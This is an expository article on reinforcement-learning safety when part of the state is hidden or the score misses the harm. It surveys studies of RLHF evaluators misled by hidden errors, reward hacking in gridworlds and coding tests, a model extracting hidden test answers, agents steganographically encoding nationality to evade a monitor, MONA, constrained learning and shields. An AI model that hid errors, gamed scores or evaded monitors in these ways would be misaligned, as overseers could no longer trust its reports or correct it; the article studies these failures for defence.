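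In a safety analysis of the Cruise crash, Koopman (2024) notes that much of Quinn Emanuel's report concerns who knew what and who said what to whom. The firm did not interview the regulators who accused Cruise of withholding information. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Official documents can also lack detail. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, the entry for the cause of the Cruise defect is just "NR".

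Even a complete and impartial accident report would describe only the occasions when a rule went wrong. The published reports do not count how many needless emergency stops Uber's one-second pause prevented, or how many collisions Cruise's cars avoided by pulling over. A pause that prevents 100 rear-end collisions for every serious crash it makes worse might be a reasonable risk, but one that prevents only one minor collision for every such crash is probably a bad rule. An investigator who studied only the serious crash would see the harm in both cases and could not tell which one applied.

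## When the score misses the harm, does a short horizon help or hurt?

In Tempe and San Francisco, the cars' software lacked information it needed. An agent can also do harm when it has the information but whoever scores it does not. For example, a pump controller that detects every crack will still run cracked pumps fast if it is scored only on the water pumped that day.

A longer planning horizon can make matters worse if the agent can interfere with its own score. Suppose the score does subtract 60 for each burst pump, but only through a recorder that the controller can disconnect. Each step covers one pump's whole service life, and one pump in ten is cracked. With the recorder connected, the controller runs only the cracked pumps slow and averages 9.6 per pump. If it gives up 2 units once to disconnect the recorder, it can run every later pump fast and score 10 on each, although their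 true value averages only 4.

Disconnecting loses 2 units, which take five pumps to recover at an extra 0.4 per pump. With a discount factor of γ, disconnecting is worthwhile only if 0.4γ/(1 − γ) > 2, or γ > 0.83. A controller that considers only the current pump never disconnects. In the original pump example, however, the short horizon made the agent ignore a failure 20 steps away.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

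*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, when the human evaluators have only a partial view. In RLHF, evaluators compare pairs of runs and choose the better one, a program learns a score that predicts their choices, and the model then learns to maximise that score. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluators see everything relevant. The paper assumes that the model sees the whole state but the evaluators see only observations of it, such as a log file.

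The main example is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. It can install a package and let any errors appear in the log, install it and discard the error messages, or skip the installation. If it discards the messages and the installation fails, the log is empty, just as it would be if the assistant had skipped the installation.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −4, and skipping the job 0. Installations succeed half the time. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant skipped the job, so it estimates the value of the outcome at −0.4.

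| Policy | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install openly | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Skip | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Training on this evaluator's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. If the evaluator suspected a hidden failure behind more than half of all empty logs, installing openly would score higher. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of the problem, the trained policy switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the point their theory predicted.

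They define two ways in which such training can go wrong. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which the evaluator's estimate exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better to the evaluator.
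- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but is truly worse.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with an assistant that logs nothing when an installation succeeds. The user would rather not read a long log, but a suspicious user may take the missing entry to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then learns to print pages of detail to prove it did the work. Neither definition requires the assistant to intend anything.

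Their central theorem states that at least one of these problems must appear when a policy that is optimal by the learned score but not in truth is compared with one that is optimal in truth but not by the score. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that the evaluator chooses between runs according to their expected returns, with some randomness.

The reason is short. Let J be a policy's true value, J_obs its value to the evaluator, and E⁺ and E⁻ its average overestimation and underestimation errors. By definition,

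J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that is optimal by the score has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so the left-hand side is larger for it. So either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. In the installation example, the left-hand side is 1.8 for hiding errors and zero for installing openly.

This argument holds for every discount factor, so planning further ahead doesn't remove the problem. The theorem doesn't establish how much harm results, and it describes policies that are optimal for the score, which real training rarely produces.

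One remedy is to model what the evaluator could see. If an empty log led the user to choose a run, the training program can estimate what the user believed and adjust the score. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases. Ordinary RLHF found the truly best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. The method needs an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs, and even a perfect model may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so feedback on logs cannot show how much the user minds errors being discarded.

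### When the agent must pay to see its reward

Sometimes nobody knows the reward for a step unless someone measures it. Suppose running pumps fast damages the bearings in either every pump or none, and the controller assigns equal probability to each case. Running a pump slow gives a reward of 6. Running it fast gives 10 without damage and 2 with it, or 6 on average. A technician can measure the damage afterwards, which reduces the reward by 1.

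A controller with ten pumps should run the first one fast and have the technician measure the damage. The first pump is then worth 5 on average, and each of the other nine is worth 8, because the controller runs them fast if the first was undamaged and slow if it was damaged. The total is 77, compared with 60 for never measuring. A controller that considers only the current pump doesn't call the technician, because 5 is less than the 6 it gets without measuring.

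A poorly designed score can have the same effect at any horizon. If the score treats unmeasured damage as no damage, running fast without a measurement appears to be worth 10 every time. This rewards the controller for avoiding the technician, so a designer needs to treat a missing reward as unknown, not zero.

### Visible reward and hidden performance

In 2017, Leike and colleagues published AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments for studying such problems. In five of them, the agent receives a visible reward while the researchers also track a hidden performance score that reflects what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, for instance, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a circular track, and the agent gets reward for crossing arrows on the track in the right direction. It can instead collect reward by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow and back off.

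In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the nine environments into text and gave them to four language models. The prompt contained the grid and the possible moves but did not explain the goal or the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The table shows some of the average results.

| Environment | Model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
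|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a square that carries a visible penalty only while a supervisor is present. The models took this path with or without the supervisor there, so they were not exploiting the supervisor's absence. In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered.

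An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. Safe Interruptibility tests whether an agent avoids a square that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well because it mistook the square for an item to collect and walked into it.

The models weren't told the goal, which may explain some of their low scores. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in Boat Race by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, which raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Missing instructions therefore explain much of that model's failure, though it still did far worse than the Thinking version did without any instructions.

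The training experiments are better evidence of what models learn from a flawed score. Four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were trained directly on the visible reward. Before training, they performed badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training, the two largest earned a visible reward of about 22 in Boat Race and a hidden score near zero, because they had learned to step back and forth over one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. In Distributional Shift, where the reward includes everything the designer cares about, training worked well at every size.

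Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, arguing that the models are competent enough to find a rewarding trick at once and so never try the better strategy. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the trick but did not prevent it, and neither did a longer history of past moves, more randomness or feedback on individual steps. But the Boat Race results suggest another explanation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned a visible reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models got for stepping back and forth. Even a model that had discovered laps would have gained little visible reward by switching to them, however far ahead it planned.

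### When cheating decides the score

Evaluators of much stronger models face the same difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This term measures ability, not how far ahead the model plans. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

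METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

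The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts. If they count as failures, as METR normally counts them, the time horizon is 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because too few long tasks remain. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest could be too high, since any cheating that METR failed to notice counts as success.

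These are test results, so they don't show what taught the model to cheat. METR finds it reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt enough to detect. It warns that if later models seem to misbehave much less, they may only have learned to evade detection.

### Training one step at a time

If evaluators can't detect every trick, they could instead try to remove the agent's incentive to prepare one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method that targets multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, an agent gets a high score through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps, such as disconnecting the recorder and then running cracked pumps fast.

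Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the immediate reward plus everything the agent earns later. MONA instead maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and r_A is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Training works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the program splits the run into single steps.
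2. For each step, the overseer judges the action's future usefulness without seeing what actually followed.
3. The program adds this approval to the immediate reward.
4. It makes actions with a high sum more likely and ignores all later rewards.

The discount factor is effectively zero. Engineers also shorten horizons when data are scarce, but here the reason is that the reward itself is wrong, which more data wouldn't correct.

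The overseer's approval makes MONA very different from training on raw short-term reward. The table shows the original pump example with an added overseer, who judges the future consequences of each action without discounting them.

| Training signal | Run fast | Run slow | Inspect first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward only | 10 | 6 | −1 | fast |
| With approval from an overseer who knows that one pump in ten is cracked | 4 | 6 | 8.6 | inspect |
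| With approval from an overseer who has never heard of cracks | 10 | 6 | 9 | fast |

The informed overseer subtracts 6 from running fast to account for the expected failures and adds 9.6 to inspecting to account for the earnings that follow. An agent with no foresight of its own then makes the best choice. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a MONA agent acts optimally if the overseer's approval equals the true future value under an optimal policy. They also prove that if the approval equals the future value of following an expert, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

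If the overseer has never heard of cracks, the agent is no better than one trained on immediate reward. An ordinary agent with a long horizon could have learned about the failures from experience, provided that its score counted them. A short horizon therefore helps when the agent might manipulate its score, but hurts when the danger is a late harm that the score would have recorded and the overseer doesn't expect.

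### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct. The code's reward depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, and the rating of the tests counted a tenth as much.

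Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and the code passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get 0.7 and the code passes them all. Ordinary training adds a tenth of the rating to the pass rate, so it favours the trivial tests, which score 0.07 + 1 = 1.07 against 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for the thorough ones. MONA updates the test-writing step using only the rating term, which favours the thorough tests by 0.09 to 0.07.

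The real experiment followed this pattern over ten training runs for each method. The models with ordinary training learned to write correct but overly simple tests. They got a higher measured reward than the MONA models but did worse on good tests that the researchers kept back. Both kinds of models tried the trick during training, so MONA's success was not merely due to its models never finding it.

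In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from its own summary whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an honest agent could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

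The MONA agents roughly reached this limit and the ordinarily trained agents exceeded it, although the monitor almost never found a mention of nationality. The summaries conveyed it through their tone. A teacher with the same income and expenses got a favourable summary if she was Welsh and a sceptical one if she was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agents' performance dropped sharply, but the MONA agents' did not.

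The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's released data, that the agent with ordinary training used this trick in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. For the MONA agent, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

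Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. This is good evidence that MONA changes the incentive as well as what the agent happens to try. But the approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, so these results show what MONA does with a nearly perfect overseer.

Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but it blocked the camera less often than an agent with very noisy approval. So a bad overseer can be worse for safety than no overseer.

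### Where the approval comes from

Trying to improve the overseer's judgement by showing it what the action led to brings the problem back. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because that led the frozen copy to the "right" decision.

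The same thing can happen if the overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market that estimates how well each summary will score. Traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying why. The overseer would then approve of the trick without understanding it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan makes sense to the overseer, not on its results.

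Heath tested a less ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox. One simple program learned from example runs to predict intended behaviour, another learned to predict the camera trick, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval. The best resulting agent never used the trick but did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of cases.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. One of the two programs had also learned to recognise the trick, whereas MONA is supposed to work even when the overseer can't recognise it.

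### What the overseer cannot foresee

MONA still rewards a trick that works within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long code. Farquhar and colleagues argue that evaluators can usually detect and fix one-step tricks more easily than multi-step ones. They therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, because a single larger step might do serious damage.

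In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) questioned how much of the success in the programming experiment came from MONA. If the rating covered only correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and MONA would give the model no reason to avoid the trivial ones. Lindner replied that the rating model probably also gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considers this realistic, because people tend to find the first steps of a trick odd even when they don't see where it leads. The team had not run the experiment with a rating for correctness alone.

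The answer is reasonable, but it means MONA needs an overseer who at least slightly prefers the right action. Someone who has never heard of cracks has no such preference and would see an inspection as a waste of time. Ordinary training used the same rating and still produced trivial tests, so a slight preference was not enough without the short horizon.

Filan also raised an argument that Richard Ngo, a critic of short-sighted training, had made in 2020. To judge an action's future usefulness, an overseer has to predict what will follow, and may be wrong. Ngo's example is an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph, expects a book that will sell well, and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. The approval then rewards the first step of a long-term scheme, even though the AI was trained with a horizon of only one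 step.

Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this. Their analysis shows that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a bad plan sound good, but no incentive to use that action to make later approvals easier to get. An agent could therefore write a misleading justification for running a pump fast, but training would not reward it for first spending a week winning the overseer's trust.

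### Short-sighted training and far-sighted reasoning

A one-step training horizon limits which consequences can change the agent's policy, but not how far ahead the agent thinks when it chooses an action. Language models first learn to predict one small piece of text at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs. A MONA agent could likewise learn to predict what a cracked pump will do 20 steps from now, because this helps it choose actions that an informed overseer will approve.

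The designers want this kind of far-sighted reasoning, but the agent may also use it for a goal it acquired elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue tricks that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage. MONA training would work against such a scheme only if at least one step earned less immediate reward or overseer approval than the honest alternative.

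A short-sighted agent can also begin a trick by accident. If the first move happens to earn a good immediate reward, the agent may make it for that reason and then be able to exploit the resulting situation. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a search for tricks, but because it can happen, they cannot prove that MONA rules out any class of tricks.

A longer horizon usually brings more reward, but not always. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The second agent pursues a reward two steps away that leads to a large loss just beyond it. Changing a horizon by a few steps can therefore have effects that a designer wouldn't expect.

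### The price of staying within the overseer's understanding

MONA also discards good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Suppose the pump controller can detect cracks but the overseer can't. The best policy is to run only the cracked pumps slowly and inspect none. The overseer knows only that one pump in ten is cracked, so inspecting still gets the highest score. The controller learns to inspect pumps whose condition it can already detect, giving up 1 unit each time to satisfy the overseer. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

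Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point with a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so a human overseer would not have approved it. In Go, winning or losing is a complete and accurate score, and a long horizon was the right choice.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time and to improve monitoring instead, since people could still detect and correct most cheating. METR's finding a year later only partly fits that advice. METR often caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, but it could not turn what it caught into a reliable measurement, and it does not know how many attempts it missed. Farquhar and colleagues make an exception when the monitor might miss some disguised failures and even a low rate of them would be unacceptable. A developer in that position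 has to decide whether the overseer's foresight is good enough to replace what the agent could have learned from the results of its own actions.

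## How can an agent be kept safe when part of the state is hidden?

MONA protects against a harm only if an overseer can foresee it. When designers can name the harm in advance, such as a burst pump or a collision, they can also limit how much of it the agent may cause on average, or block every action that might lead to it.

### A limit on expected harm

A constrained POMDP keeps reward and safety cost apart. At each step the agent receives a reward r and incurs a safety cost c, which might be 1 for entering a dangerous square and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for a policy that maximises

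E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over all possible runs and d is the limit. The designer doesn't have to decide how much reward a collision is worth, only how much harm to tolerate.

Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, measured the effect of such a limit in a simulation where an agent crosses a grid of 49 squares, some of them unsafe, to reach a goal on the far side. The agent never sees its position. Instead, it receives one of five signals, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", and one signal in ten is random. Its moves are also unreliable. It earns a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and incurs a safety cost of 1 for each step on an unsafe square, both discounted at γ = 0.9.

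The limit was about 0.692. Zaccaria and colleagues used planning programs that knew exactly how the grid worked, so these figures are roughly the best any agent could do.

| Policy | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Position hidden, with the limit | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Position hidden, no limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Position visible, with the limit | 4.162 | 0.692 |

The limit cut the safety cost of the agent with hidden position by almost half and its reward by 12%. An agent that always reached the goal after nine steps would earn about 3.9, and one that always took ten would earn about 3.5, so the limit delayed the agent by roughly one step.

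Hiding the agent's position reduced its earnings more than imposing the limit did. An agent that could see its position earned more with the limit than an agent that couldn't see its position earned without the limit. The agent that couldn't see its position had to be more careful, and in some unsafe squares it tended to head for the edge of the grid instead of the central corridor.

### What a learning agent achieves

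A real agent usually has to learn how its world works. Zaccaria and colleagues propose an algorithm for this and say it is the first with guarantees on both reward and safety cost after a finite amount of training under partial observability. It treats a window of recent observations and actions as if it were the state, then repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the future reward and safety cost of each action in each window.
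2. Make actions more likely if their reward minus λ times their safety cost is high.
3. Raise λ if the policy's expected safety cost is above the limit, and lower it otherwise.

λ acts as a penalty for causing harm, and the algorithm adjusts it until the agent roughly keeps harm within the limit. The table shows results averaged over all the policies the algorithm produced in 10,000 rounds.

| Past actions in the window | Reward | Safety cost above the limit |
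|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

Memory improved both reward and safety, but every version exceeded the safety limit. With the longest window, the safety cost was about 0.93, a third over the limit, and the reward was still slightly below that of the planner, which stayed within the limit. Early, half-trained policies probably account for part of the excess. The guarantee also covers only the average over training, so neither the final policy nor the agent's behavior while it learns is guaranteed to be safe.

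These results also somewhat overstate the agent's performance, because the program computed each policy's reward and safety cost exactly within the simplified model. When the agent had to estimate them from sample runs, it generally did worse on both.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called filter stability. Suppose two agents have different histories and therefore different beliefs. If both then take the same action and receive the same observation, their beliefs must move closer together by at least a fixed fraction, κ. Old evidence then fades, and the error from forgetting it is at most

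2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²,

where l is the number of past actions in the window. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, a window of four actions gives a limit of 12.5, although no policy in the grid can earn more than 10. Bringing the limit below 0.1 would take eleven actions, and a table with an entry for every such window would need about a quadrillion entries.

The assumption fails for a cracked pump. A crack persists, so an alarm from long ago is still evidence about the pump today. If later readings carry no information about cracks, two controllers with different alarm histories should never agree on how likely a crack is. A controller with a short window discards the alarm anyway, and the theorem doesn't cover how much harm this causes.

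### How a limit can let the harm through

The limit applies to discounted safety cost, so it can fail to prevent delayed harm when the agent's planning horizon is short. In the pump example, suppose the owner assigns each burst pump a safety cost of 60 and sets a limit of 1 per pump. One uninspected pump in ten is cracked, so running them all fast has an expected safety cost of 6 per pump, above the limit. But the cracked pumps burst 20 steps later, and discounting at γ = 0.9 reduces the expected cost to 0.73. The agent therefore stays within its limit even though it bursts one pump in ten.

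Designers can avoid this by discounting harm less than reward. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier system, Safe-SLAC, uses a discount factor of 0.99 for reward and 0.995 for safety cost. At 0.995, the expected failure cost of running fast would be 5.43, so running every pump fast without inspection would exceed the limit.

The limit still applies only to the average safety cost. Without discounting, the agent could inspect five of every six pumps and run the sixth fast without inspecting it. Its expected safety cost would be exactly 1, and it would earn 8.83 per pump before counting failures, compared with 8.6 if it inspected them all. About 17 of every 1,000 pumps would burst. That may be acceptable to the owner but not to someone standing next to an uninspected pump.

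In the grid experiment, the planner's best policy within the limit also chose at random, at the start of each run, between a policy that kept to the limit and one that exceeded it.

### Blocking every action that might be unsafe

A shield is stricter because it blocks any action that could, according to a model, lead to an unsafe state, however unlikely that is. Engineers had already built shields for agents that see the whole state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined shields with deep reinforcement learning for agents that see only part of it, which to their knowledge nobody had done before.

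Their shield works as follows:

1. Engineers list the unsafe states and every transition and observation that can occur. They don't need the probabilities.
2. Before training, a program works out which sets of possible states are safe. A set is safe if some policy is certain to avoid every unsafe state, and sure to reach the goal eventually, whichever state in the set is the true one.
3. While the agent runs, a tracker keeps the set of states it could be in. After each action it adds every state the action could have led to, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation.
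4. The shield allows an action only if every observation that might follow leaves the agent with another safe set.

The safe sets serve the same purpose as the terminal set that keeps a receding-horizon planner safe, except that the agent doesn't know which state in the set it occupies.

The tracker starts with two possibilities for the pump, "intact" and "cracked". Running fast would burst a cracked pump, so the shield blocks it. The agent may still run the pump slowly or inspect it. If the inspection finds no crack, only "intact" remains and the shield allows fast running. If it finds a crack, the shield allows only slow running.

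The discount factor doesn't affect what the shield blocks, because the program that finds the safe sets checks an unlimited number of future steps. At γ = 0.9, the unshielded agent assigns a value of 9.27 to running fast and 8.60 to inspecting, so by the agent's measure the shield lowers the value of each pump by 0.67. For an owner who counts failures in full, the shield raises the value of each pump from 4 to 8.6.

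Because the shield ignores probability, it can be too restrictive. The pump's alarm can sound falsely or fail to sound, so no number of readings can rule out either state. After enough silent readings, an agent with a belief would be nearly certain that running fast was safe, but the shield would still forbid it. The shield can lift the restriction only after evidence completely rules out the unsafe state.

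### What shields did in training

Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six grid tasks. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. In Evade, the agent has to get past a faster robot that it can see only at close range, although it can use a move to scan the whole grid.

The table shows unsafe episodes for agents trained with REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. For the last two rows, the researchers began removing the shield after 1,000 episodes.

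| Training | Unsafe episodes during learning | Unsafe episodes after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the mathematics because the shield used a correct model of each grid. They confirm that the software works, but not that the method would be as safe with an uncertain model.

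Removing the shield suddenly reveals more about what the agent has learned than removing it gradually. A shielded agent never experiences what the blocked actions lead to, so it has no reason to avoid them by itself. Similarly, the agents that always had a key stopped checking for it. Gradual removal lets the agent try a few of the blocked actions and learn from the penalties while the shield still stops most of those actions.

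Giving the agent the tracker's list of possible states, without the shield, did not make it safe. The list shows where the agent might be, but the agent still has to learn from experience which actions are dangerous there. The list did help agents learn faster, because it summarised a history they would otherwise have had to learn to remember.

Shields often helped agents learn the task too. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, whereas a shielded one reached the goal after about 47, so it received the reward far more often. The benefit was small in Evade. A random agent reached the exit 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% with one, because the shield helps the agent avoid danger but doesn't direct it towards the exit.

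### Building a shield in parts

Computing the safe sets quickly becomes difficult as models grow, because the number of possible sets doubles with every added state. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into overlapping parts and builds a smaller shield for each. The parts might be the four quadrants of a grid, or one part might handle fuel and another collisions. The agent may take only actions that all the small shields allow.

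Each part also includes the states just across its border, so a shield can block a step into a trap in the next quadrant. The next shield covers what happens after the agent crosses.

The table gives the time needed to build the shields, with a cut-off of about 28 hours.

| Task and grid width | One shield | In parts |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 | Not finished | 1,605 s |
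| Refuel, 10 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Evade, 8 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade, 16 | Not finished | 9,601 s |
| Intercept, 10 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 | Not finished | 4,601 s |

In Refuel, a rover must reach its goal without running out of fuel, and in Intercept, the agent must catch a robot before it escapes. Building in parts made no difference on tiny grids but saved a lot of time on larger ones.

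The model sizes that Carr and colleagues list don't support their claim that the new method handles environments a hundred times larger than existing methods can. The largest model for which a single shield finished had 10,368 states, and the largest listed model that only the new method could handle had 49,235, about five times as many. The paper gives no total size for the widest Evade grid, which may be larger.

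Agents with either kind of shield had no unsafe episodes. During learning, 90% of runs succeeded with a single shield, 75% with a shield split into parts and 25% with no shield. After learning, the success rates were 95%, 95% and 40%. The counts of unsafe episodes for agents without a shield, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those in the 2022 paper, even though that paper averaged over six tasks instead of four. The counts probably come from the earlier experiments, so they don't count as a replication.

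### Showing the agent hidden facts during training

Engineers who train an agent in a simulator have access to the whole state, even if the finished agent will not. They can use this privileged information during training and then remove it. *PIGDreamer* does this for simulated robots that must reach goals or push objects while avoiding hazards.

Once deployed, the robot sees only small images from its own camera. During training, the system learns two world models, which predict what will follow from an action. One learns from the camera images and the other from privileged facts, such as the robot's speed and the positions of the hazards. The policy uses only the camera-based model, but the components that judge it by predicting reward and safety cost use both, so they can give more accurate feedback. Training also pushes the camera-based model's internal summary of the scene towards a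 summary built from both sources. Before deployment, the engineers switch off everything that needs privileged facts.

On average over three tasks from a benchmark called Guard, privileged information raised reward a great deal but did not improve safety.

| Training method | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| No privileged information (SafeDreamer) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 |
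| Copying a teacher that sees everything | 1.08 | 11.87 |

Huang and colleagues say that PIGDreamer meets its safety limits with close to zero safety cost, but some of their own results are inconsistent with this. Its average safety cost was 6.0 against a limit of 2 in a comparison on four other tasks, and costs ranged from 0.93 to 2.01 in another comparison on five tasks. They ran each of these tasks only three times, so chance may explain some of the difference.

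Copying a teacher that sees the hidden state can fail badly, as the pump example shows. A teacher that sees cracks runs intact pumps fast and cracked pumps slow, and it never inspects because it doesn't need to. A student that can't see cracks sees only that the teacher runs 90% of pumps fast. If it copies the teacher's most common action, it runs every pump fast, and one in ten bursts. It also never learns to inspect, because the teacher never inspects.

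PIGDreamer avoids this by letting the policy learn from its own actions. When Huang and colleagues removed the step that brings the two summaries together, most of the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the camera images already contained clues to the hidden facts and that training taught the robot to use them.

No training method can enable a deployed agent to infer a fact that doesn't affect what it observes. For example, a pump controller may be given information about every crack during training, but if its sensor readings don't reveal cracks, it can't determine whether a new pump with a 10% chance of being cracked actually is. At best, it has learned when an inspection is worthwhile.

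Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of their method. For a belief b, they average the best value of each possible state, Σₛ b(s) V*(s), and prove that this average is at least as high as the best an agent can achieve knowing only b. For the pump without discounting, the two values are 9.6 and 8.6. But only an agent that sees the crack can earn 9.6, so the theorem doesn't show that privileged training produces a better policy for an agent that can't see it.

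The PIGDreamer paper also concludes that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. Its proof assumes that the agent picks the action with the highest value, which makes sense for reward but not for a safety cost, which the agent should minimize. If the agent instead picks the action with the lowest safety cost, the inequality in the proof reverses. The experiments therefore support PIGDreamer better than the theory does.

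### How often designers leave hidden state out

All these methods require the designer to recognise that part of the state is hidden. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) checked 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity for eleven common mistakes, including overlooking hidden state. Hidden state matters a great deal in this field because an attacker may hold stolen passwords or a foothold in the network that the defender can't detect.

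Every paper made at least two of the mistakes, and the average was 5.8. Counting partial cases, the least common mistake appeared in 19 papers and the most common in 47. Failure to deal properly with partial observability was neither the least nor the most common, so it affects between about 30% and 70% of the papers. 22 papers also didn't fully specify the state, which makes it hard for a reader to tell whether anything was missing from it.

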